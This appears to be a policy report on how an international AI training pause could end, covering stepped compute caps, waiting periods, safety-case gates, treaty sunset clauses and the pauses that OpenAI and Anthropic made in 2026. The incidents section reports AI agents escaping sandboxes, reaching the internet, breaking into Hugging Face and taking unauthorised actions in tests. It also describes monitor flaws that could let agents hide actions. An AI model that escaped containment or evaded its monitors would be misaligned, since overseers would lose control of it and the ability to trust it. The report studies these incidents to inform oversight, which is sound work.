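| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^27 | 0.3 | 0.01 |

If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, leaving the cap unchanged for two years raises effective compute ninefold, nearly as much as a tenfold increase in the cap would. Governments that wanted effective compute to grow tenfold every two years would therefore hardly need to raise the cap. If efficiency improves 6x a year, they would have to cut the cap to about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP to meet the same target. To keep capability constant after a failed gate, they would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year, even at the 3x rate.

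If governments raise the cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP after three years, effective compute will be 270 times its original level if algorithmic efficiency has grown 3x a year, or about 2,200 times if it has grown 6x. Governments should judge the step against the latest models that researchers have studied. If developers have trained new models at the old cap every year, using the newest methods, the increase over those models is only tenfold. If nobody has trained anything for three years, the first new model combines a larger run with three years of untested methods. A pause that allows regular training under the cap therefore makes the first step safer.

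The smallest cluster worth monitoring shrinks at the same rate. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, can perform about a fifth of 10^24 FLOP in a year. At 3x a year, its owner could match the original cap with a year-long run begun about 18 months into the pause, and at 6x, about 11 months into it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, points out that cheaper chips add to this effect. As a given level of performance gets cheaper, more people can afford it, while the richest developers can afford even better models.

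Once a gate has shown that models at a given level are safe in anyone's hands, inspectors no longer need to find clusters that can train only models at that level. A tenfold increase in the limit offsets about two years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year, or 15 months at 6x. When a gate fails, the dangerous level stays the same but the number of chips needed to reach it keeps falling, so a long delay at one gate could force inspectors to search for ever smaller clusters.

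### How fast algorithms improve

The rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain, and the 3x a year that Scher and colleagues cite is only one estimate. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022, or about 2.5x a year. Some estimates for language models are higher, including 6x and 16x to 60x a year. At 16x, a cap of 10^24 FLOP held for three years would end up allowing models as capable as those that needed 4 × 10^27 FLOP at the start.

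People disagree partly because efficiency gains come from many sources. The online essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* breaks them down by cause and credits mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text, with a twofold or perhaps threefold gain. A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, objects that the essay relies on a paper that tested six innovations, when the field has produced more than 40. If the untested ones each bring a modest gain, the total could be much larger.

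A cap would probably slow some of this progress. Until 2022, developers followed a mistaken rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of data it learns from. The essay suggests that the mistake survived for years because it made little difference until training runs became huge, and because finding it required many expensive runs. Researchers under a cap would have fewer chances to make such discoveries, though they could still improve small models.

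Nobody can predict how fast training efficiency will improve, so a treaty body should measure it. Each year it could train small models with the latest methods and record how much compute they need to match last year's scores on a varied set of tests. If they need one-sixth as much compute as last year's models, efficiency has improved sixfold, and the body should plan a smaller step than it would after a threefold improvement. Small models would not show improvements that only appear in large ones, so the body should also compare models trained at the cap.

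### Compute overhang

If developers keep buying chips and improving their methods during a pause, they will be able to train far larger models the day it ends. This unused capacity is called a compute overhang. Suppose the largest run a company could afford grows fourfold a year and training efficiency grows threefold a year. After three years without training, the company could increase effective compute about 1,700-fold in a single run.

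Without a pause, the company would have reached the same level gradually over those three years, through many intermediate models. The overhang is dangerous because developers and governments would face a far more capable system without having learned from slightly weaker ones.

If the limit rises in steps, developers will train intermediate models again, because no single run may use all the chips. Steps do less to limit the other uses of an overhang. A company can run millions of copies of a permitted model or thousands of experiments under the cap, and it can apply every improved method in its first new run. A government that leaves the treaty can use its whole stock of chips at once. The parties could reduce this risk by limiting chip production during the pause and raising the cap early enough that little unused capacity builds up.

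### Other limits that could rise in steps

Under a training cap, inspectors can check whether a planned run is legal before it starts. But the cap doesn't account for better methods or limit how long a finished model may reason about a problem, and both can make a model more capable. Governments could instead raise a limit on research computing, a ceiling on capability or the speed at which new models may help build their successors.

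*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, sets out options for limiting the compute that companies spend on AI research. During a full pause, a company would have to spend all its compute on running existing models for outside customers. When training resumes, it could be required to spend at least 70% on serving customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Publication is meant to discourage cheating, because a company that did capabilities research under the name of safety would be paying for research that its competitors could also use. The group would start the safety share at 5% and raise it once the system works.

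This approach covers the thousands of small experiments that a training cap misses, but it has its own loopholes. A company could pay a customer to generate training data and then buy the data back, so the group would forbid such purchases. If a company doubles its stock of chips, a 5% limit allows twice as much research, and governments would have to cut the share or set a limit in FLOP per month. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that because each step in capability requires multiplying the compute used, American companies that gave up a big share of theirs would lose less ground to Chinese rivals than people expect. By the same reasoning, research compute would have to fall a long way before progress slowed much.

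On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal to limit capability itself. They argue that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it became too intelligent, according to NDTV Profit. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they would measure capability by perplexity alongside other evaluations.

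A ceiling on capability applies whether a model improved through more compute or better algorithms. Developers can measure perplexity throughout a run, so they could stop training when a model reaches the limit. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also doesn't specify the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The ceiling would rise with human capability, so much would depend on how that is defined. If it includes what people can do with AI help, each better assistant would raise the ceiling for the next one.

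Because capability measurements can be unreliable, governments would do better to combine this ceiling with a training cap. The cap would limit how far any run's capabilities could exceed expectations, and the ceiling would stop a run whose methods worked unexpectedly well.

### Waiting periods

Amodei published his own proposal the same day. He wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and may extend it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. After a pause, governments could start with a long wait and shorten it in steps.

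Researchers keep using older models during the wait, so its effect depends on how fast models improve. If new models give researchers 5% more help every three months, a 90-day wait reduces that help by about 5%. If the help doubles every three months, the same wait cuts it in half. A waiting period therefore slows progress most when progress is fastest. The AI Futures Project thinks this could make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself, because if they are right, they would lose little by agreeing to it.

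*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the group's modelling of the delays. In the median result, a 60 to 90-day wait delays full automation of AI research by about 2 months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait delays the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if developers keep to it throughout the acceleration.

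Lifland stresses that these medians come from wide distributions. The result for the longer wait also depends on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. But Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might release ten small updates, none significant alone, and never have to wait. The real delay could then be much shorter than the modelled one, unless the rule compares each update with the last model that completed its wait.

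Delaying a training run has much less effect. In Lifland's model, postponing a pretraining run by six weeks, as Anthropic has done, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. He thinks the real delay would be slightly longer. The effect is probably small because researchers keep improving their methods while they wait, and the later run uses those improvements. Repeating a short wait for every model can therefore achieve more than one longer delay.

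Lifland would make the waiting period longer, and the group suggested about nine months in its earlier proposal. The waiting period would also postpone the point at which a misaligned model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. The public would probably get new models before the developer's own researchers could use them, which would give society more warning. To enforce the rule, auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. An exception for safety research would be valuable, but companies could use it to hide other work.

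### Caps against safety-case gates

The weakness of all these limits is that they slow safe work as well as dangerous work. A government could instead require each developer to argue that the risk from its work is acceptable before continuing. Amodei has proposed capability thresholds of this kind.

The AI Futures Project has described how such a gate might work. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk from each company's work over the coming months, and the government would set a maximum, for example a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. The group offers this figure only as an illustration, for a case where the United States acts without China. If three companies each ran this risk for 17 months, the combined chance of a catastrophe would be about 40%. By comparison, the American aviation regulator allows a one in a billion chance of catastrophic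 failure per flight hour.

Even so, the group considered a well-run system of this kind the ideal. If inspectors catch a model trying to pass its own goals to its successor, the company should withdraw the model and repair it. A risk limit would give the company a reason to do so, while a compute cap would only slow it down. A risk limit would also give companies a reason to choose safer but less efficient designs, such as models that reason in readable text. The extra time would come when AI is most capable and most dangerous. Limiting research compute to a constant share gains most of its time earlier, when the risk is lower and the AI systems are less useful for safety research.

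The objections to such gates are mostly about the people who would have to make them work. Assessors would need to accurately estimate risks that nobody has measured, under pressure from companies with a lot of money at stake. A government could use these judgments to punish a company it disliked, whereas a compute limit applies to every company equally. An assessor looking at the next few months might also overlook longer-term effects. For instance, a company might contain its own model well while rivals steal it or train on its outputs. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game.

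By December 2026, AI Futures Project opposed using safety cases to control the pace for now, and Lifland favours caps on research compute instead. This is mostly a change of emphasis, because the group had always wanted to start with simpler measures. It had recommended starting with a temporary pause, then moving to compute limits or waiting periods, and finally limiting risk once competent assessors exist. Governments leaving a pause could follow the same order. They could raise a compute cap in small steps at first, check at each gate whether assessors had correctly predicted the model's failures, and give the assessors more authority only if they had.

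### How *AI 2040: Plan A* raises the ceiling

AI Futures Project's most detailed account of a stepped return is the fictional scenario in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2040* calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. A member of the team told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the purpose is to spread the change over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

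In the scenario hardlyworking1 describes in *Executive summary*, countries first declare their computing facilities, and the whole world pauses new training runs while governments negotiate. Training then resumes on condition that companies publish their algorithms. Regulators try to make most further progress come from larger training runs, because they can control chips much more easily than ideas. This would keep compute caps useful for longer, though publishing the algorithms also gives any secret project access to them.

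From the early 2030s, new models may not exceed a capability limit that rises over time. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the scenario, the two governments raise this limit at the same time and rate. Neither can then gain a lead by pressing for a larger increase. Existing companies train the models in monitored data centres, and people everywhere can use them.

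The governments raise the ceiling as fast as they safely can because delay is also dangerous. The scenario assumes that inspectors find 98.5% of all chips and that China hides the rest. The group calculates that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the hidden chips. The ceiling therefore has to rise fast enough for the lawful research to finish before then.

In the scenario, the governments stop raising the ceiling in the mid-2030s, when AI reaches the level of the best human experts. They don't yet trust these systems, so they rely mainly on containment. Network connections are so slow that copying a model out of a data centre would take decades, and guards search everyone who enters or leaves. Large numbers of contained AI systems then work on alignment. The governments raise the ceiling again only when people are very certain that the systems are aligned,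 which happens around 2040 in the scenario. Astral Codex Ten favours waiting until 2100 if the work takes that long.

This stopping point is the plan's most debatable choice. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* describes the target as AI just capable enough to take over AI research and technical safety work, and calls the explanation for stopping there "pretty fuzzy". A plausible reason is that weaker systems couldn't finish the safety research, while stronger ones would add danger before they were needed. But the MIRI draft aims to prevent AI from gaining this ability, which could make limits on compute ineffective. Lifland would accept either agreement. Under Plan A, governments would have to maintain the ceiling for years while systems that could break through it were already running.

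## How AI companies ended their own pauses in 2026

The stepped return in *AI 2040* is fictional. In the only known real cases, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped and restarted frontier training in 2026. Each company set its own conditions for resuming and decided for itself whether it had met them.

| Pause | What stopped | Condition for resuming | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Stronger security and monitoring | Two weeks |
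| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | More evidence of alignment | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Manual review and better monitoring | Several weeks for most of the training |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Confidence in added safeguards | 11 days |
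| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Satisfaction with safety and security progress | At least six weeks |

### OpenAI's summer pause

On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training because AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In the same incident, its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided separately for each kind of work whether it could resume. On 7 August it also concluded that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached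 the Critical level for cyberattacks.

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* doesn't give the dates, but it says the company had not paused all research, training or products. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says it restarted on 28 August.

The security conditions required a stronger sandbox for any work that ran code written by a model. They also required that a single breach not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI applied the strictest version of these conditions to Astra and to all cyber work. On 18 August, many Astra workloads were still waiting to move into the new environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first.

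The condition for the largest run was much vaguer. OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment but did not specify how much. Altman explained the slowdown in similarly general terms. He wrote that OpenAI had always promised to act if it felt that capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

OpenAI also made it easier to stop again. Its new monitoring system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule favours stopping when staff are unsure, which would also suit a treaty. The monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. Experts consulted by Fortune (2026) said that investigating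 the Hugging Face attack probably took another $4 million to $15 million of computing.

### Anthropic's summer halts

According to Axios, Anthropic said on 14 August, while OpenAI was tightening its rules, that Anthropic's most capable models would not require a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its training.

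Anthropic paused some AI training after three incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions during tests. It had removed the models' usual cyber safeguards for these tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In Anthropic's account, summarised by Fortune (2026), its Mythos 5 model at first believed it was in a simulation and kept reasoning its way back to that belief.

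Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks, it also stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the sets of tasks and tools a model practises with. Most of this training had resumed by the time of the disclosure. Some environments stayed closed until staff had reviewed them by hand and updated the monitoring tools, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, a short news summary by AInauten.

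Anthropic's halt lasted several weeks and was mostly over by 31 August, so it had probably begun by the middle of the month. If so, Anthropic was telling the public that no pause was needed while part of its own training was halted. That statement is compatible with the halt, which affected some training environments rather than a whole model, but nobody outside the company could have known about the halt.

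Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios reports that each reassigned team had to meet security exit criteria before returning to its old job. This requirement gives the people who most want to resume a reason to finish the safety work, but also a reason to declare it finished too early, so someone outside the team should check it.

### OpenAI's eleven days in September

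OpenAI's second pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, probably on 20 September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) gives that date for the incident. OpenAI's own post, as quoted by The Tribune, states that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so the pause also began on 20 September. NDTV dates the incident to 2 September, but this is more likely an error, because it would mean that OpenAI waited 18 days before pausing.

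The pause was broader than in the summer. According to Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported at the time that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

The incident came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. The model involved may not have come from that run, but OpenAI had spent the summer strengthening the barriers between its models and the internet, and had judged them good enough to resume its most ambitious training. It was wrong about at least one barrier. OpenAI did contain the incident and pause again, so its ability to stop proved more reliable than its judgment that it was ready to resume.

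OpenAI's evidence for resuming the second time came mainly from attacks on its own defences. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, explains that containment matters more for models in development than for released models, because they may not have finished their safety training. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of their sandboxes. They found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used and mistakes in how it had set up its systems. These weaknesses let agents escape, reach the live internet and communicate when they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before training resumed.

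OpenAI concluded, in a passage The Tribune quotes, that its agents had no easy way to get online without the monitors noticing. This does not rule out a model finding a difficult route and hiding that it used it, and fewer routes will be difficult for more capable models.

A list of repaired flaws also doesn't show how many are left. Two teams searching independently could provide a rough estimate. Suppose one team finds 30 flaws and the other finds 20, including 12 that the first team also found. The second team has found 40% of the first team's flaws. If it has also found 40% of all flaws, there are about 50 in total. Together the teams have found 38, so about 12 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to miss the hardest flaws to find. Even so, a treaty body could set a maximum for the estimated number of undiscovered flaws, which would be a better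 test than whether a company has fixed everything it found.

OpenAI resumed training under a tighter rule than before the pause. Its frontier models now train without any internet access and practise on a stored copy of web pages instead. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that this restriction will last until better safeguards justify wider access, but that OpenAI did not describe those safeguards. The condition for lifting the restriction is therefore as open as the condition for ending the pause was.

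OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. Under a treaty, other governments would want notice before training resumed, while they could still object.

### The review by METR and Redwood Research

The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published a summary of a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. Another might have let OpenAI's coding agents bypass security restrictions and act with all the permissions of the person using them.

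Each organisation sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The reviewers could not independently reveal what OpenAI had removed. They expect more transparency in future reviews.

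OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The review covered the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding that system during the review. The findings are good evidence that outsiders can find problems a company has missed, but they are not evidence that the system was safe when training resumed on 1 October.

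The review took three weeks, from 21 July to 11 August, about twice as long as the September pause. OpenAI would have had to stay paused much longer to get a similar review of its new defences before resuming. A company has a strong reason not to wait while its rivals are still training, but a treaty that stops every developer could easily allow three weeks for a review.

Outside review also depends on how much the company lets reviewers see. thezvi praises AI companies for letting evaluators in but argues that the companies have not fully delivered the "employee-like access" they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

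### Anthropic's delayed training run

In its latest halt, Anthropic delayed its next model's initial training from November to January. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei called it a precaution, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, and smaller research projects are continuing. Anthropic has also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of another during testing.

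Anthropic wants to use the delay to protect its model weights from theft and to make its models' behaviour more reliable. It is moving more than 100 employees to safety work and has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. As with OpenAI's repairs, the number fixed doesn't show how many remain.

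Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that Amodei promised a longer delay if Anthropic is still dissatisfied with its progress in January. Under this wording, training starts in January unless Anthropic decides against it. OpenAI's condition in September instead kept training paused until the company was confident. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear or the work is late. A treaty should follow OpenAI's version, because it requires those who want to resume to produce the evidence.

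Neither wording specifies what would count as enough. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The author still believes there was a real delay. Anthropic had told investors in October that it had delayed a new model by more than a month, and a false statement to investors carries legal risk. That is evidence of the delay, but Anthropic alone will judge whether the work is done. The delay is also voluntary under Anthropic's policy, from which the company removed an earlier promise to pause when a model outgrew its safety controls, as Firstpost reported.

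The announcement did not obviously hurt Anthropic. Its shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to WPXI, but the rise is hard to interpret because, as Tech Trenches notes, index funds had to buy the stock then. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, however, a delay of this kind postpones dangerous capabilities by only days.

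### Coordinated pausing

Researchers had proposed a more demanding arrangement three years earlier. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
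4. The developers analyse the danger and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume only once they reach certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree in advance to pause together, submit to one shared auditor, or be required by law to pause. Alaga and Schuett consider the scheme promising but warn of practical and legal obstacles, especially that an agreement between competitors to stop work might break antitrust law.

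In the summer of 2026 OpenAI carried out the second and fourth steps alone. Its disclosure reached its competitors, and Anthropic then found breaches by its own models. Anthropic paused several weeks later because of those breaches, not because a rival's model had failed a test. The two companies had meanwhile signed a joint letter on pacing the frontier, according to Axios, but neither company's return to training depended on the other's.

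Models at several companies can exploit configuration errors like OpenAI's, and Daily Sabah reports that Google and Meta have also disclosed cases of models doing things in tests that their developers had not planned or had prohibited. But an error at OpenAI is not evidence of one at Anthropic, so stopping everyone could have been excessive. A sensible version of the third step would have other developers pause only the same kind of work until each had checked its own barriers.

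Shared thresholds would also have prevented OpenAI from restarting its largest run on evidence that only OpenAI had judged sufficient, and stopped its competitors from using the delay to get ahead. But neither the scheme nor the companies have set out such thresholds in enough detail for a treaty.

### What governments can learn from the companies

The companies' experience supports resuming training in parts. OpenAI sorted its work by risk, let some of it restart within days, gave priority to safety research and kept the most dangerous run on hold for longer. Anthropic reopened most of its training environments but kept some closed. An international body could do the same after a pause, for example by allowing small runs for alignment research before any run that would produce a more capable model.

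The cases are much weaker evidence about how to end an international pause. Each company was mostly repairing faults that it had found or could look for. Governments would be waiting for researchers to learn how to control systems that nobody has yet built, and that work can't be scheduled like a repair. Only one of the companies' conditions directly concerned alignment. OpenAI wanted evidence before its largest run but, unlike with its other conditions, gave no standard for it.

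The companies also gave up relatively little, because they kept selling their existing products and continued much of their research, and the completed pauses lasted weeks. A pause of several years would leave far more money and equipment idle, so the pressure to end it would be greater.

Most importantly, each company could restart without anyone else's consent. An international pause would require governments that distrust each other to accept the same evidence. If OpenAI had needed Chinese inspectors to approve its containment, the inspectors would have wanted to try breaking it themselves, and OpenAI would have worried about what they might learn. Nothing in 2026 tested whether such a dispute could be settled, because no company in the completed cases held back its models until an outsider reached a verdict.

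## A fixed end date or an open-ended halt

Governments in an international pause may fail to agree on whether to resume training, so their treaty needs a default rule for what happens to the limits in that case.

A sunset clause ends the limits on a set date unless governments renew them. A condition-based halt keeps the limits until governments agree that developers have met the conditions. Either can produce a pause of any length, because governments can renew a sunset clause repeatedly and developers may meet the conditions early. The choice matters when governments disagree, because the limits then end under a sunset clause but stay in place under a condition-based halt.

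Suppose a treaty binds only the United States and China, and at a meeting in 2032 each government independently has a 70% chance of wanting to keep the limits. There is a 49% chance that both want to keep them, a 9% chance that both want to lift them and a 42% chance that they disagree. The limits therefore have a 49% chance of continuing if they expire unless both governments agree to renew them, and a 91% chance if they stay in force unless both agree to lift them.

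The default also affects bargaining. Under a sunset clause, a government that wants to resume training can demand concessions in return for renewing the limits. A condition-based halt gives that leverage to governments that want to keep the limits, because they can demand concessions before agreeing to lift them.

### Designs in between

Drafters can combine the two defaults in several ways:

- **A minimum term** keeps the limits in place until a certain date, after which a different rule applies. Researchers and chip makers can then plan for at least that long.
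- **A renewal vote** repeats the sunset at regular intervals. If the vote requires unanimity, any one party can end the limits, while a majority rule makes them more durable.
- **A review date** obliges the parties to meet and reconsider the limits, which stay in force if the meeting decides nothing. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer works this way, with a review at least every four years.
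- **A partial default** raises the limit by one small step if the parties are deadlocked, and keeps the inspections.

The AI Futures Project recommends a temporary pause for American companies as a first step. This also combines the two approaches, because the pause would end when rules for resuming training are ready rather than on a set date.

### What became of four treaties

Finke's review includes four arms-control treaties with fixed or minimum terms. In the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their nuclear arsenals, and New START was its eventual successor.

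| Treaty | Term | Default at the end of the term | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | About 14 years | Limits continue until a member gives two years' notice | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | 25 years | A conference chooses how long to extend it | Members made it permanent in 1995 |
| START, 1991 | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Limits lapse | It lapsed in 2009 |
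| New START, 2010 | 10 years, with up to five more | Limits lapse | Members extended it in 2021, and it lapsed in 2026 |

START lapsed while the United States and Russia were still negotiating New START, which took effect 14 months later. Missiles take years to build, so neither side could gain much in that time, but AI developers could gain far more. Training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months, according to the statistician William Fithian in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. A company could train two such models one after the other in 14 months.

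Another weakness of New START was that it could be extended only once. The United States and Russia agreed on that extension in the last weeks before the treaty would have expired. To keep the limits past 2026, they would have needed a new treaty, even if both wanted to continue.

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the size and guns of warships. It stayed in force by default, but any member could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice. Several members had already violated it, at least in spirit, by the time Japan gave notice. The default could not keep a major power in the treaty, but the notice period gave the others time to prepare.

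The NPT's first 25 years worked as a trial period. Some governments were unwilling to accept a permanent treaty in 1968 but could agree to a long one. When the term ended, a conference could extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, but the text did not include an option to let it end. A pause could work the same way, with a conference in the pause's fifth year choosing between several schedules for raising the limit, none of which removes it at once.

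### The case for waiting as long as it takes

Scher and colleagues would keep the pause in place for as long as alignment research takes, so any end date chosen now would be a guess. If the time needed were equally likely to be 3, 8, 15, 30 or 50 years, a five-year pause would end too early in four cases out of five. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10% chance of human extinction as unacceptable, and note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

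A pause that lapsed on a set date would also end abruptly. The growth rates used earlier for the compute overhang were fourfold a year for the largest affordable run and threefold a year for training efficiency. At those rates, a company's first run after five years without training could use about 250,000 times as much effective compute as its last. Regular training under the cap or limits on chip production would make the jump smaller, but a sunset clause alone includes neither, and it removes the gates that would break the increase into steps.

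An announced end date can also cause trouble before it arrives. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, describes a race between two countries. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Your country has good reason to rush if it expects its rival to, but otherwise it should probably hold back, because rushing would raise the risk to its own people from 10% to 50%.

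As a fixed end date approaches, a government may conclude that its rival is getting ready to rush, and so begin its own preparations. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, because each side does best by cooperating if it trusts the other to cooperate.

In a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by rushing no matter what the other does, a known end date is even more harmful. In the last year, neither government has future cooperation to lose, so both rush. If both foresee this, they have less reason to hold back the year before, and so on back to the start. Carlsmith thinks AI may be closer to a stag hunt, where each side prefers to hold back if the other does, at least if both governments take the danger seriously. Restraint could then last until the final day, but only if each government trusted the other to want a renewal.

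Carlsmith thinks even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference. He also thinks that what people learn may make a particular restraint unwise on balance while a serious risk of misalignment remains, and he does not conclude that governments should wait until the risk is gone. Concentration of power is one of his main concerns, because an international regime strong enough to restrain AI may also centralise control over its development.

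### The case for a short pause

In the 2023 forum debate, a critic argued that a brief pause might be defensible but an indefinite one would probably do more harm than good. The critic thought there was a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than a decade with no predictable end date. A pause meant to be temporary could become this kind of halt if governments demanded proof of safety before lifting it, because a capable model might hide its intentions even from careful inspectors. People who wanted to protect their jobs might also campaign to keep the pause in place.

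A temporary halt can become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany ordered a three-month moratorium on its oldest nuclear reactors, and the moratorium became part of a phase-out of nuclear power. Biologists agreed in 1974 to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, but they resumed most of them after agreeing on safety rules the following year. They had a practical way to sort experiments by risk and match the containment to the risk. The stepped limits and gates described earlier could do the same for AI, but only if people trust the tests.

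The critic's other main argument is that enforcement gets harder as training gets cheaper. The price of computation has historically halved every two to three years. At that rate, if governments made hardware ten times as expensive, falling prices would cancel the increase in about seven to ten years. The critic feared that a pause lasting more than a few decades would require something close to a global police state, and that its habits of surveillance and distrust could outlast the pause.

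The fear of a police state is a strong objection to waiting for decades, but it does not show that limits should lapse on a fixed date, because a treaty whose limits stay in place by default can still end after three years. The critic also thought the case for catastrophe relied too much on abstract arguments rather than the behaviour of real AI systems. That complaint was more reasonable in 2023 than it is now, because AI agents have since broken out of their test environments and attacked a real company.

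Another objection to a long halt is that the industry would be hard to restart. Researchers would take other jobs, investors would put their money elsewhere, and factories would switch to other products. After ten years, few people might remember how to manage a training run on 100,000 chips. OpenAI restarted within weeks in 2026, but it had kept its staff, its equipment and most of its business.

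A slow restart and a compute overhang are opposite risks. *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing and company safety policies, warns that progress after a partial pause could be much faster than if there had been no pause. The outcome depends on what companies are allowed to do during the pause. If they keep buying chips and improving algorithms, they can restart at once, and the danger is a sudden jump in capabilities. If governments shut down chip production and algorithm research, the restart will be slow. Regular training under the cap would reduce both problems, because developers would keep their skills and governments would see what the latest methods can do.

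### Finke's five-year timetable

Finke recommends a sunset clause that can turn into a condition-based halt. It would work as follows:

1. The limits take effect, and the parties set up an organisation to work out the relaxation conditions.
2. Within five years, the organisation proposes conditions covering AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change.
3. If the parties accept the conditions, the agreement enters its next phase, in which the limits can rise once the organisation finds that developers have met the conditions.
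4. If the parties can't agree on the conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.

The organisation can't impose its conditions, because Finke expects some governments to fear AI more than others and wants to avoid conditions that some would find too strict or too lax. If unanimity seems unlikely, the treaty could name a smaller group of countries whose agreement would be enough. Finke doesn't say whether the parties could repeat the two-year extension. If they agree on neither conditions nor an extension, the limits presumably lapse when the agreement's five-year term ends.

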